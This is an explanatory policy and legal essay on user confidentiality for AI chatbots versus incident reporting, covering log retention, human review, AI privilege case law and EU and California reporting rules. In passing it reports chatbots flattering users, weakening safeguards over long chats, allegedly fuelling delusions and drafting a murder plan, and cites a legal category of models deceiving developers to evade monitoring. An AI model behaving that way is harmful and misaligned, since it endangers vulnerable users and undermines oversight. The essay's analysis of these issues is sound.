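# Can confidentiality for AI users coexist with outside reporting of AI incidents?

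## What users are promised, what gets reported, and to whom

The company that runs an AI chatbot (its provider) normally keeps conversation logs, which record what the user and the system said to each other, along with account data and any use of tools. These logs contain things people would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, or keep to themselves. They are also often the main evidence when an AI system contributes to someone's harm, and regulators, police, courts, auditors and researchers all have reasons to want them.

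A woman confided in ChatGPT on the night she killed herself, and her mother is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to the death, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The conversation the daughter had in confidence is probably the best evidence there is for her mother's case of how the chatbot behaved. In a similar suit, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the plaintiff alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them.

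In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. The company said ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. An investigator would need the full log to see this deterioration. It is for the court to decide whether anything like this happened in the mother's case.

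### The path of a message

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the content of a user's ChatGPT messages along with the IP address, device details, time and approximate location. The user's account can also hold a name, date of birth and payment information.

Software checks the exchange first, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of these checks. Fast classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and suspect, screen prompts and answers during the conversation. Slower classifiers that use more computing power then review whatever the fast ones flagged, and other monitors periodically search aggregated logs for failures that the live checks cannot catch. These layers still miss many problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe a message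 is. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents, though such incidents are rather different from harmful chats.

ChatGPT keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it or has already separated the text from the account for training. Anthropic, the provider of Claude, also removes deleted chats within 30 days in its consumer products. But if its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*. Investigators may therefore have no record of a failure that the classifiers missed, since that chat can be gone a month after the user deletes it. Anthropic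 has closed part of that gap for its most capable models. Since June 2026 it has kept all their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Courts can override any of these schedules. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the company did so for about three weeks before telling users, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*.

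People also read some of the logs. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained safety reviewers at OpenAI examine what the classifiers flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate to a more in-depth investigation. If the conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

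Contractors also read chats that have raised no suspicion. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and grade the replies. They do not see usernames. But they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses and where the person may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, and acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Part of the contractors' job was to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, which several lawsuits connect with suicides, so here too OpenAI was giving up some user privacy for safety. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for users who opt in. Google (2026) warns Gemini users that human reviewers may help with safety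 work even when they have turned activity saving off. Two ChatGPT users have since brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about human review of their chats, according to *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Law360).

### What the law protects

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on information except in stated cases. A doctor who learns that a patient drinks must not tell the patient's employer, but the law may require her to report certain infections to a public authority.

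Privilege is a rule of evidence, and it is stronger where it applies. It lets a person keep a communication out of legal proceedings even when a court demands it. For example, a client who has written to a lawyer for legal advice can refuse to produce the letter, however useful it would be as evidence.

Data protection law, of which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known example, governs what personal data an organisation may collect, keep and share, and for what purposes. It works quite differently from a duty of silence, as the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* shows. Constantin explains that the court held that an organisation's duty to inform people about a transfer of their data applies when it collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. On that reasoning, OpenAI cannot defend its disclosures about human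 review by pointing out that contractors see no usernames.

Data protection law covers ordinary consumer chats in Europe and, less consistently, in some American states. As of August 2026, these chats have no legal privilege, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" to change this. Users get roughly as much confidentiality as the provider chooses to write into its own policy. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms.

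### Reports about systems and reports about users

An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is a near miss if a chatbot gives a suicidal user instructions for suicide and the user never acts on them.

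Legislators have defined reportable incidents more narrowly, and their definitions differ. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened, such as a death that the system directly or indirectly led to. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Three require harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury, only that a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. A single suicide after a long conversation fits none of California's four categories but does fit the EU definition, though whether it must be reported depends on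 the type of system.

A system report informs an outside body about what an AI system did, while a user referral informs the police or another authority about a named user. Much of the apparent conflict between privacy and reporting arises because people on both sides of the argument confuse the two. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a November 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the allegation is true, the same chat log could support both kinds of report. The system report would describe how the model reinforced a delusion and then helped plan a killing, and its author could write it without knowing who the woman was. The user referral would have to name her, because its purpose would be to warn the police about her.

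### Five routes out of the company

*System reports to regulators.* These reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a public authority in the EU. They cover the product and version, the dates, the harm and the likely cause, and deadlines range from hours to days. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" Answering it doesn't require the user's identity, but it may well require the user's words, because an investigator has to see what the user typed to learn why a safeguard failed. People name themselves, their relatives and their employers in what they type.

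The purpose of a user referral is to identify someone. In 2025 OpenAI was willing to refer threats against others to the police but not cases of self-harm, "to respect people's privacy". The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada has since led to heavy dispute over that kind of threshold. Some warnings go to parents instead of the authorities. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about acute distress, without access to the chats. The largest group of referrals that OpenAI publishes concerns suspected child sexual exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases, in the first half of 2026. The page gives no figure for the referrals to police that the company makes on its own initiative.

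*Disclosure in court and to criminal investigators.* Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American police need a warrant to get the content of chats, but only a subpoena for account details such as a name and email address. They may need neither in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Litigants in civil cases can also demand records. OpenAI (2026) asks them to identify the account, for instance by email address, and may object if they have not first tried to get the chats from the opposing party. It promises to notify users where the law allows. These requests therefore usually start with a known person, but a case about the system as a whole, such as the *New York Times* suit behind the 2025 preservation order, can extend to the logs of people not involved in the dispute.

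Governments make few requests to OpenAI for chat content, but the number is rising fast. They made 13 in the second half of 2024, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for that period, and 75 in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure. In the first half of 2026 they made 146. These totals exclude American national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so for almost all of them a government demand for their chats remains very unlikely.

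To check whether a provider's controls work as the provider describes, an auditor tests whether the classifiers flagged what they should have and whether reviewers followed the escalation rules. The auditor needs a sample of logs and the decisions staff made about them, but doesn't need users' names.

*Access for researchers.* Researchers study patterns in large sets of conversations, such as how often safeguards fail late in a long exchange. They need many logs, and sometimes a code that links one person's chats, because, as OpenAI itself observes, some risks show up only across conversations. Researchers don't need names either. OpenAI's policy already allows it to share data with third parties after de-identification, which means removing details or making them less specific so that a record no longer identifies a person. However, de-identification can fail, and Sidhu and colleagues cite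 attacks that recovered sensitive information from de-identified data.

### What the reports are for

Wei and Heim distinguish between incident reporting for safety learning, which aims to prevent further incidents, and reporting for accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible for an incident that has already happened. They write that one scheme could in principle do both, but that such schemes are rare in practice because the two aims require conflicting designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to a body that may fine it for them, so a scheme built for learning often relies on confidential reporting, in which the receiving body knows who reported but does not reveal it. This protects the reporter, who may be an engineer or a whole company, but not the person whose words are in the log, so an argument for reporter confidentiality is not an argument for user confidentiality.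 User referrals fit neither purpose well, since their main aim is to stop a particular person from doing a particular thing.

Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, has called the tension between safety and user privacy one of the "hardest questions" the company deals with daily, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*. There are four competing views on how to resolve it. Supporters of a legal privilege, including Altman, want the law to protect chats as it protects conversations with a lawyer or a doctor. Supporters of incident reporting want regulators to have the record of what a system did, mostly without needing to know who was using it. Others think a provider that learns of a serious threat should tell the police and name the user. A fourth group wants chatbots whose conversations the provider cannot read at all, for instance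 through confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that its own operator cannot see into. These groups disagree about whether the provider should be able to read the log, whether a user's name may leave the company without a court order, and who decides that a case is serious enough. Even the two views most protective of users, legal privilege and unreadable chats, differ on whom to guard against. Privilege keeps the conversation from the courts but leaves it with the provider, while anyone who distrusts the provider would guard against the provider first.

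## The case for legal privilege over conversations with AI

Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in a post on X in June 2025, a few weeks after a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, but did not say which conversations the privilege would cover or what exceptions it would have. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026), by two American law professors, makes a more careful argument for narrower protection. It argues that existing law, properly read, already protects some of what people type into chatbots when they need legal help.

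### Candour and the therapist's notes

The traditional argument for privilege is that people have to speak freely to get good help. A client who expects his lawyer to repeat his words in court will leave out the damaging facts and get worse advice. On this theory, privilege deprives courts of little evidence, because without it most of the damaging statements would never have been made. Roth and Wexler also describe a second theory, based on dignity, that someone in legal trouble should be able to talk to at least one person who is on their side, even though courts lose real evidence as a result.

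The Supreme Court relied mainly on patients' need to speak candidly in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which created the federal psychotherapist privilege and is the obvious precedent for an AI one. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot a man dead, and his family sued her. They learned that she had since attended about fifty counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker, and asked for the notes. Redmond and the social worker refused. The trial judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt her case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

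The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the notes were privileged. Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets federal courts develop privileges in the light of "reason and experience", and Justice John Paul Stevens gave several reasons for this one. Therapy depends on patients talking about things so painful or embarrassing that the mere chance of disclosure could stop them. The public benefits when people get effective treatment. Courts would gain little evidence by refusing the privilege, since an officer who expected a lawsuit would say less to her therapist. Every state already had some version of the privilege, and federal courts would undermine those state protections if they didn't recognize one too.

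The Court extended the privilege to social workers partly because they treat people who cannot afford a psychiatrist. It also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against the patient's privacy case by case, since a patient has to know before speaking whether the conversation will be protected.

In a footnote, Stevens added that the privilege must sometimes give way, for instance when only a disclosure by the therapist can avert a serious threat of harm to the patient or others. Lower courts have disagreed about what the footnote means. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit read it as allowing a therapist to testify about such a threat in some cases. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits held that a therapist may warn people about a dangerous patient, but that prosecutors still cannot use the patient's words at trial.

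Much of the reasoning in *Jaffee* applies to chatbots. People tell them about suicidal thoughts and failing marriages, and some of those people cannot afford a therapist. But fifty states had already adopted the psychotherapist privilege when Stevens wrote the opinion, and an AI privilege has no comparable support.

Supporters of a privilege also have to explain why hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots without one, since the candour theory justifies protecting only what people would otherwise hold back. Their best answer is probably that many users don't know their chats are unprotected and will become more guarded as more chats turn up in trials. That may be right, but it is a prediction. Justice Antonin Scalia raised much the same objection in his dissent in *Jaffee*. He doubted that fear of a future lawsuit keeps many people out of therapy, and noted that the law has never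 protected what people tell their mothers.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Roth and Wexler's argument, which depends much less on predictions about candour, begins with the shortage of lawyers. Public defenders in San Francisco, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, recently risked jail for contempt of court rather than take on more cases. Under Supreme Court precedent, a criminal defendant has no constitutional right to a lawyer unless the case ends in a jail sentence, and people in civil cases have no general right to one. Someone without a lawyer may well ask a chatbot whether to accept a plea offer or how to cross-examine a witness. If prosecutors can read those questions before trial, they learn the defence's strategy, which they would not have learned if a lawyer had typed the same prompts.

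For people who do have a lawyer, Roth and Wexler rely on the rule that attorney-client privilege covers some conversations with non-lawyers who help the lawyer do the job, such as interpreters or accountants. Under the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the helper must be "necessary, or at least highly useful". The court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer sends for and one the client brings along. So on Roth and Wexler's reading, a client who decides on his own to use a chatbot to organise his facts or put them in terms his lawyer will understand can at least try to show that he needed it.

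One could reply that interpreters and accountants supply a skill the lawyer lacks, while a chatbot mostly makes up for the lawyer's lack of time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting too. This probably works against an absolute distinction between lacking skill and lacking time, but it helps less in courts that apply the test strictly. The federal appeals court in Boston has said that the helper must be "nearly indispensable" and that convenience isn't enough, and the one in New York has refused to protect conversations that merely gave the lawyer significant help. Most uses of a chatbot would fail a test that strict.

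For people with no lawyer, the relevant protection is the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation from the other side. It covers material that parties prepare themselves, though lawyers often describe it as protecting lawyers' notes. The federal rules of civil procedure cover material prepared "by or for another party", and the criminal rules cover documents "made by the defendant". In civil cases, an opponent can overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get it. The doctrine also requires a real prospect of litigation, so a tenant who asks a chatbot about her rights months before any dispute with her landlord would probably not be protected.

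Courts disagreed about this before chatbots existed. In 2017 a federal court in Alabama refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about topics to raise with his lawyers, because precedent there excluded anything a client had prepared.

### *Heppner* and the rulings against it

The best-known ruling on chatbots and privilege came from a fraud case in Manhattan. Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about thirty-one documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*,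 Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents (Rakoff, 2026). A jury found Heppner guilty in May, according to the Kiowa County Press.

Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege on three grounds:

- Claude is not a lawyer, and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers isn't privileged. Rakoff thought that this settled the matter by itself.
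- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, he wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

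Rakoff held that the work-product doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, and that Heppner had acted on his own. He found the criminal rule about documents "made by the defendant" irrelevant because it limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had taken these documents with a search warrant.

Roth and Wexler think that Rakoff asked the wrong question about privilege, because Claude could be a necessary helper without being a lawyer. They also dispute the point about confidentiality. The law requires a client to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation private, but not to study the fine print of an online service or check whether someone has tapped his phone. A client who confides in an impostor is still protected if he reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost even under their own test, because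 he might not have been able to show that he needed Claude.

Rakoff's remark about lawyers' instructions supports the larger argument for privilege. A defendant might have protection if his lawyer has time to tell him to ask Claude about something, but he has none if his lawyer never returns his calls. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the effect of a lawyer's instructions among the questions that *Heppner* left open, along with the treatment of private AI tools and of providers whose privacy policies promise more.

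Several civil courts have sided with the person using the chatbot. The first was a federal court in Michigan, which decided *Warner v. Gilbarco* on 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff gave his ruling orally. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer for discrimination and, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, was representing herself after falling out with her lawyer. The company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. The court refused, reasoning that AI programs are tools and that using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. In March a federal court in Colorado took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*, although the company there had asked only for the name of the AI program.

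Two state courts followed in June. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company that had its own lawyers. The court still ordered the company to hand over pages that weren't work product and to list every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT.

A day later, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI itself. A lending company was suing its former president, John Recchio, who was representing himself. The company wanted the prompts he used to draft his court papers, as well as any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) adopted the Colorado court's view that people can reasonably expect some privacy from these tools even though they know a company stores what they type. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The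 Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to. Attorney-client privilege generally requires secrecy from outsiders. A litigant loses work-product protection, Lee and colleagues explain, only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much likelier that an opponent will get it. Storing notes with Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore defeat the privilege but leave work-product protection intact. The courts do disagree about whether a person's own preparation counts as work product when no lawyer asked for it. Roth and Wexler seem to have the better argument on that point, at least for civil cases, because the federal rule expressly refers to material prepared by a party.

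But all four civil rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit. None of them would help someone who told ChatGPT about his drinking or suicidal thoughts, the sort of conversation Altman's comparison with doctors brings to mind.

### Warrants, and how often governments use them

*United States v. Kim* involved a warrant for chats held by OpenAI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses Richard Kim, a former Goldman Sachs employee, of taking about $4 million from Zero Edge, the start-up he ran, to trade cryptocurrency and gamble in an online casino. On 15 June 2026, his lawyers asked the court to block the warrant (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). They argued that the warrant was too broad and that Kim's prompts would reveal what he and his lawyers had said to each other. Judge Lorna Schofield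 told OpenAI that day not to respond until she had decided.

A week later she rejected the challenge. Roth and Wexler cite her order as an example of the general rule that privilege does not prevent police from seizing material under a valid warrant. But a judge may have a separate team of prosecutors, or an independent lawyer called a special master, remove privileged material from the seized files before the trial team sees them. So a user who loses a challenge to the warrant can still keep some of the chats out of the trial.

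OpenAI counts three kinds of government request separately: non-content requests for account details, content requests for the conversations themselves, and emergency requests. For four of the five half-years since the start of 2024, the numbers received were:

| Half-year | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
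| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose about eighteenfold in two years. Governments mostly get the conversations they ask for. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 6 of 8 requests in early 2024 and 10 of 13 later that year. But it disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. Emergency requests nearly tripled in the next six months, according to OpenAI's latest figures. Anthropic reported receiving no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025.

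These counts understate how often chats become evidence, because police can also take them from a user's own phone or laptop. The Claude documents in *Heppner* came from the defendant's home, so they would not appear in a count of requests to Anthropic.

### Objections

Rakoff's main objection to an AI privilege, which he took from the law professor Ira Robbins, is that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship. Lawyers, for example, are licensed professionals who owe their clients loyalty and face discipline for betraying them. Courts tolerate the secrecy partly because lawyers can be held accountable, and one who helps a client plan a fraud can lose her licence. A chatbot is not licensed, and OpenAI's own terms leave the company wide discretion to share what users tell it.

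Roth and Wexler can reply that the privilege already covers interpreters and accountants, who don't owe a lawyer's duties either. That reply works for their own proposal, because those helpers serve a client who has a lawyer. It gives little support to Altman's broader proposal, which would protect conversations that involve no professional. Supporters of that proposal would do better to accept the objection and make such duties a condition of the privilege. A legislature could first require providers to put users' interests ahead of their own and penalise them for breaking confidences, then grant the privilege only to services that comply. *Jaffee* offers some support for this, since the therapist in that case was a state-licensed social worker.

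The law also gives no such protection to a private diary. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and then writes the same thing in his diary. The government can't force the lawyer to repeat the confession, but it can read the diary to the jury. They use the example to correct critics of *Heppner* who argue that the defendant's chats were protected because he never waived the privilege. The example is also a problem for Altman, who needs a reason why a confession typed into ChatGPT should get more protection than one written on paper. Presumably the reason is that ChatGPT answers, so the user is consulting it for help. But people also consult friends for help, and the law does not protect those conversations.

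Any privilege also keeps some evidence out of court, sometimes in very serious cases. Roth and Wexler mention the suspect in recent Florida killings who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. They think his prompts should remain available to prosecutors, and under existing doctrine they would, because privilege doesn't cover requests for help in committing or hiding a crime. They also note that whoever claims a privilege has to prove that it applies. But the exception for crime and fraud doesn't cover a plain confession, so a user who typed "I killed him and I can't sleep" would probably be protected under a privilege modelled on *Jaffee*. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people would type such things without a privilege, and so far they seem to.

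Robbins doubts that a privilege limited by purpose could work. He argues that people use chatbots for everything, and that judges could not sort so many conversations by purpose after the fact. A single chat can go from a recipe to a custody dispute and then to thoughts of suicide. Roth and Wexler would let courts decide case by case, with statements from the user's lawyer where they help. But this is very close to what the Supreme Court refused to do in *Jaffee*, and it means a user can't know whether a judge will later decide that she needed the chatbot. Roth and Wexler can accept this uncertainty because their argument is mostly about fair trials. An argument based on candour requires more certainty, and therefore a broader and simpler privilege, which would also keep more evidence out of court.

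### What a privilege would block

Roth and Wexler note that any federal district judge could create an AI privilege under the same power the Supreme Court used in *Jaffee*, and that many state judges could too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states this year. Roth and Wexler, writing in September, mention no bill that would create a privilege, but they treat legislatures as still free to create one. The effects of such a law would therefore depend on wording that nobody has settled.

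The most important drafting choice is whether to pair the privilege with a duty of confidentiality. On its own, a privilege would stop a court from forcing a conversation into evidence, but it would not stop OpenAI from giving the same conversation to anyone it liked. Patients can rely on their doctors' silence because doctors also owe them a duty of confidentiality. Without such a duty, an AI privilege would only partly close one of the five routes by which information leaves a provider.

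That route is *disclosure in court and to criminal investigators*. A privilege would defeat most civil subpoenas for chats, including those served on the provider, as in *Assini*. It would not stop a search warrant, but it would let the user ask a judge to filter what the police had seized. It would not affect requests for non-content data, such as a user's identity, because a privilege covers only what people say. Those made up 620 of the 794 requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026.

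In lawsuits against the provider, by contrast, the person suing usually wants the chats in evidence. If courts applied the usual exception to privilege for patients who put their own mental health at issue in a case, a man who blames ChatGPT for his delusions could not keep his conversations with it secret. When the user has died, the case may depend on who can waive the privilege on the user's behalf.

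*User referrals* would remain possible under a bare privilege, because a company that phones the police is not giving evidence in court. If the law added a duty of confidentiality, the provider would need an exception for serious threats, like the one in the *Jaffee* footnote, and its wording would determine how often the provider could name a user. Whether the provider should also have a duty to warn, as therapists have in many states, is a separate dispute. The disagreement among the appeals courts would then affect whether prosecutors could use the chat at trial. On the Sixth and Ninth Circuits' reading, they couldn't, but the police could still act on a provider's warning and stop an attack. That seems the better model for chatbots, because it lets the police prevent violence without making every flagged conversation potential evidence against the person who wrote it. It would also prevent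 some convictions. Reports of child sexual exploitation would presumably continue under any version, since federal law already requires providers to report cases they find.

A privilege would not prevent most *system reports to regulators*, since a provider can usually describe what its model did without repeating the user's words. It becomes a problem when the regulator asks for the transcript. The model's output is the best evidence of how it failed, but it also reveals much of what the user wrote, as Roth and Wexler point out about Claude's answers to Heppner. A privilege covering both sides of the conversation could withhold from an investigator the passages that explain the incident, while one covering only the user's side would keep little secret. The practical solution is probably an explicit exception that lets the regulator see the exchange but forbids it to pass the user's words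 on to prosecutors or litigants.

Auditors and researchers get their data by agreement with the provider or under a regulator's rules, so a rule of evidence would not directly affect their access. It could affect it indirectly, because the privilege requires that conversations be confidential. Rakoff counted Anthropic's freedom to share data with third parties as a reason why Heppner's chats were not confidential. If other judges reason the same way, each outsider who reads the logs will weaken users' claims to the privilege, and a provider that wants to protect those claims will have a good excuse to turn auditors and researchers away. Roth and Wexler's view would remove that excuse, because under their test, confidentiality depends only on whether the user took reasonable steps to keep the conversation private. A statute could settle the point by providing that supervised access for audit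 or research does not end the privilege.

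## The case for giving regulators the record of an incident

The main argument for incident reporting is that people outside an AI company cannot learn from failures they cannot examine. Most of what they know now comes from the news. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, two of the best-known public collections, rely heavily on press articles, and their entries lack the conversation, the system's settings and the details of any tools it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misidentified stop sign, so they probably need different repairs. A database that records only the injury and a broad technical cause would group them together.

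AI companies can see far more than outsiders, and they do investigate incidents. But Ezell and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish some of what they find, and that outsiders cannot check the quality of the analysis. Even with full access, a company may not be able to establish the cause. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause it. If OpenAI had not published that explanation, another company could easily have repeated the mistake.

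Other safety-critical industries rarely rely on volunteers and journalists alone to record incidents. Wei and Heim examined nine such industries in the United States, including nuclear power, railways and pesticides, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

This is a good argument for reporting, but a weaker one for handing over conversations. If OpenAI's explanation is right, GPT-4o became sycophantic because of its training, and users' chats could reveal the sycophancy but not its cause.

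### Who has to report, and how fast

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, one of the Act's two separate incident-reporting duties, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (in effect a product-safety regulator) of the country where it happened. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI in some regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the system can be an indirect cause of the incident, for example when it misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result.

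Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

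The maximum number of days is much the same under both:

| Harm | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 2 |
| Widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries | 2 | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 |
| Death | 10 | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 | 15 |

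The time limit under Article 73 starts when the company learns of the incident, but under the code it starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be much later. Both allow the company to send an incomplete report first. The code then requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has complicated the reporting duty in Article 73. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now start in December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. The duty may have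 little to apply to before then, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the same chapter of the Act as the postponed requirements.

Under the Omnibus, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it now reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions for regulated products and a few other cases. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. So at least two public bodies will hold information from the report.

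Article 78 of the Act requires regulators to keep what they receive under both duties confidential. The clause in Article 55, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, mentions trade secrets but not the people whose words might be in the file. Data protection law protects users instead, and the code allows for this by letting companies redact a report as far as other EU law requires.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of such an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version covered only much larger disasters, those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least a billion dollars in damage.

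### Which duties reach an ordinary chatbot

Article 73 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover chatbots, because general conversation is not one of the listed high-risk purposes. A chatbot sold for screening job applicants would be covered. One sold as a medical device could be too, but Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices.

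Article 55 covers products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if the models behind them count as having systemic risk, as the leading companies' newest models presumably do. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model is not covered. The model's developer has to report serious incidents it knows about, and under the code it should tell app makers and users about any direct channels for reporting. But the developer may never see the conversation, and the app maker may prefer not to tell the developer about the incident.

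The American laws apply to the companies that make the leading chatbots, but they cover almost nothing that happens to one user in an ordinary conversation. A single hospital admission, like the suicide considered earlier, would normally fall outside California's definition. In the EU that admission can be reportable, although a voluntary code sets out the details of how to report it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, by contrast, require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim. Such a duty applies to what someone wrote, whether or not anyone was harmed, so it could easily become a duty to report users.

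### The forms, field by field

The Commission has drafted a form for Article 73, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). Very little of it calls for anything a user typed:

| Field | Needs conversation content? | Needs identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, reference number, dates, type of report, kind of harm | No | No |
| Company submitting the report; other laws it has reported under | No | A contact at the company |
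| System's name, purpose, model, version and serial numbers | No | No |
| What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause | Yes, at least in summary | No |
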